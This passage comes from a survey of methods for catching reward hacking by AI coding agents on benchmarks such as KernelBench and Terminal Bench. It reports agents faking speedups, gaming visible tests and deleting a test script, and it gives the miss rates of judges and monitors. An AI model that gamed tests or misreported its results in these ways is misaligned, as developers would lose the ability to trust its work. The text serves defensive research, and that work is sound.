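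The hacker-fixer loop has three roles. A "hacker" tries to pass a test without doing the task, and a "fixer" changes the test to block any successful attack. A "solver" then checks that an honest solution still passes, and the change is undone if it does not. The loop repeats until the hacker finds no more attacks or time runs out. In the full version, the hacker can read the scoring code, and fixes found on one task are available for other tasks.

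For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 attack strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out 133 times. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the original test and 0% against the hardened one. When models attacked without these hints, hardening the test cut the success rate from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The hacker and fixer that produced the defences both ran on a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash.

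An attack counted as a success only if it reported a speedup of at least 12×, so the 0% success rate doesn't show that the test blocks smaller false speedups, such as the softmax kernel's 1.741×. The researchers also ran these attacks on only one task, although all tasks in that part of KernelBench use the same scoring code.

At first, the hardened test also rejected every honest kernel. To save time, the researchers had used one fixed reference solution as the solver. It did not use PyTorch's standard way of loading custom GPU code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. After they relaxed two defences, the test accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked all the attacks. Making the same change earlier, after the fifth round, raised the success rate of the published attacks from 5% to 41%.

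The loop was less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a more varied benchmark in which agents work in the command line. The success rate of published attacks fell from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Changing the test could not protect some tasks. One asked the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but the test could not distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

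### Hidden tests and judges

In Gallego's searches, the held-out test caught 73% of the gamed kernels, and 69% of its flags were correct. Another possible way to prevent gaming is to show agents more of the hidden kind of test, which gave Zhao and colleagues mixed results. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 to 9 points for a database program but increased it by 25 points for a C compiler.

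*EvilGenie* compared language-model judges, which work like GSO's HackDetector, with held-out tests on the same 308 programs written by Codex and Claude Code. Human reviewers classified 12 of the programs as hacks. GPT-5, as the judge, missed two of them and wrongly flagged three others. Most of these errors were on coding problems whose tests were faulty.

The held-out tests exposed six hacks. Some of the other hacks had already failed the visible tests, so a developer would have rejected them anyway. *EvilGenie* also flagged any change to the test files, which caused false alarms when Gemini deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed. Apart from spot checks, the reviewers examined only programs that some method had flagged, so there may have been hacks that every method missed.

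Judges may do worse on longer or more varied work. Zhao and colleagues cite a set of 517 agent transcripts covering 54 kinds of hack, in which GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks. *EvilGenie* quotes METR's results for a judge that missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR found reward hacking in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. At those rates, 1,000 runs would contain 23 hacks, and the judge would flag 19 of them along with about 45 honest runs, so 30% of its flags would be correct.

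### Transcripts and self-criticism

A transcript can reveal a hack that the final answer does not. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved computer-security challenges by finding solutions online. The answers were correct, so testing them would not have revealed the problem. But a monitor that relies partly on what agents write, like the one in Anthropic's August study, could easily miss Opus's overspecialized multiplication routine, because nothing in Opus's reasoning indicated it.

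Another option is to make the agent criticize its own work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested this technique, called retrospection, at random points or after a large jump in the agent's score. On KernelBench, it reduced the measured rate of hacking by about 17–19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench, it didn't consistently reduce the rate, and in some settings the rate increased. The study's count of hacks includes honest failures, so some of the reduction may have come from fewer honest failures.

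*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar measure on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training run. The hacking rate declined over successive versions of an agent that rewrote its own software, even though the selection process never measured hacking. The experiment does not show which changes caused the decline.

### Several methods in a live competition

In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues use KernelGuard to protect competitions in which people and AI agents submit GPU kernels. It combines expert-written rules, conservative speed limits and a language-model judge. When the judge flags a new hack with high confidence, KernelGuard turns it into a simple rule that can catch later copies with little computation.

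During a 32-day period covering three competitions on AMD hardware, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after KernelGuard was added. This is encouraging evidence from real use, but it compares two periods instead of two randomly chosen groups, so some of the fall could have other causes, such as a change in who was competing. Both counts also leave out hacks that nobody recognized.

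The figures don't include how many honest submissions KernelGuard rejected. A 1% false alarm rate would have wrongly rejected about 408 honest submissions in the second period, more than the 152 hacks. KernelGuard has a default mode and a stricter one for reviewers, which is meant to catch more hacks. Stricter checks usually raise more false alarms, but these matter less if a person reviews each one.

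### What the full system adds

None of the faster methods can show that a correct kernel, written without reward hacking, will save time in the program that uses it. Some systems for writing kernels therefore now include a downstream test. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists one called DuoDiscover, which checks its quick measurements against the true objective. AMD's *GEAK v4* adds an end-to-end test to a tool that previously evaluated kernels one at a time. Optimizing a whole system can take days, compared with hours for a single kernel.

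Suppose the photo company's agent reports that its new resizing function is 20 times as fast, taking 0.025 milliseconds per photograph instead of 0.5. The company could apply the methods roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest.

| Method | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Static scan | The program calls the new function, which contains no stored answers |
| Speed limit | Reading a 6 MB photograph from main memory at 50 GB per second takes at least 0.12 milliseconds, so the reported time is suspicious |
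| Protected evaluator | With a different photograph each time, the function takes 0.25 milliseconds |
| Judge | The function ignores every second row of pixels |
| Transcript | The agent wrote that the test photographs were too smooth for this to matter |
| Hidden tests | Landscapes pass, but photographs of printed text fail |
| Full system | Each batch finishes 2.4 seconds sooner, and 3% of customers' photographs look worse |

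Most of the claimed speedup came from the microbenchmark, which reused one photograph and so kept it in the processor's cache. The remaining 2× speedup is real. The predicted saving from it is 2.5 seconds per batch, which gives a survival ratio of 0.96, so a test of speed alone would pass the function.

If the company had gone straight to the full-system test, it would have used the reported 20× speedup to predict a saving of 4.75 seconds, and the survival ratio would have been 0.51. The company would have known there was a problem, but not whether the cause was the cache, the missing pixels or something else. The methods that take less work separate those causes. If the company does not allow functions to skip pixels, it can reject this one after the judge's finding and skip the last two tests.

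### No common test of all seven methods

No published study appears to have tested all seven methods on the same labelled hacks. *EvilGenie* comes closest, with three methods and human review, but it used short contest problems and had no downstream check. The KernelGuard results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much each part contributed.

Without a common test, we cannot tell from the error rates in different studies which combination of methods works best. Suppose two methods each catch 70% of hacks. Together they catch 91% (1 − 0.3²) if their misses are independent, but only 70% if they catch exactly the same hacks. False alarms can also add up. Two methods that each flag 5% of honest changes would together flag almost 10% if their errors were independent.

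A useful comparison would therefore record which methods flagged each change. It would need to include both genuine gains that fail downstream and hacks that survive, because a downstream-survival check is most likely to get these cases wrong.
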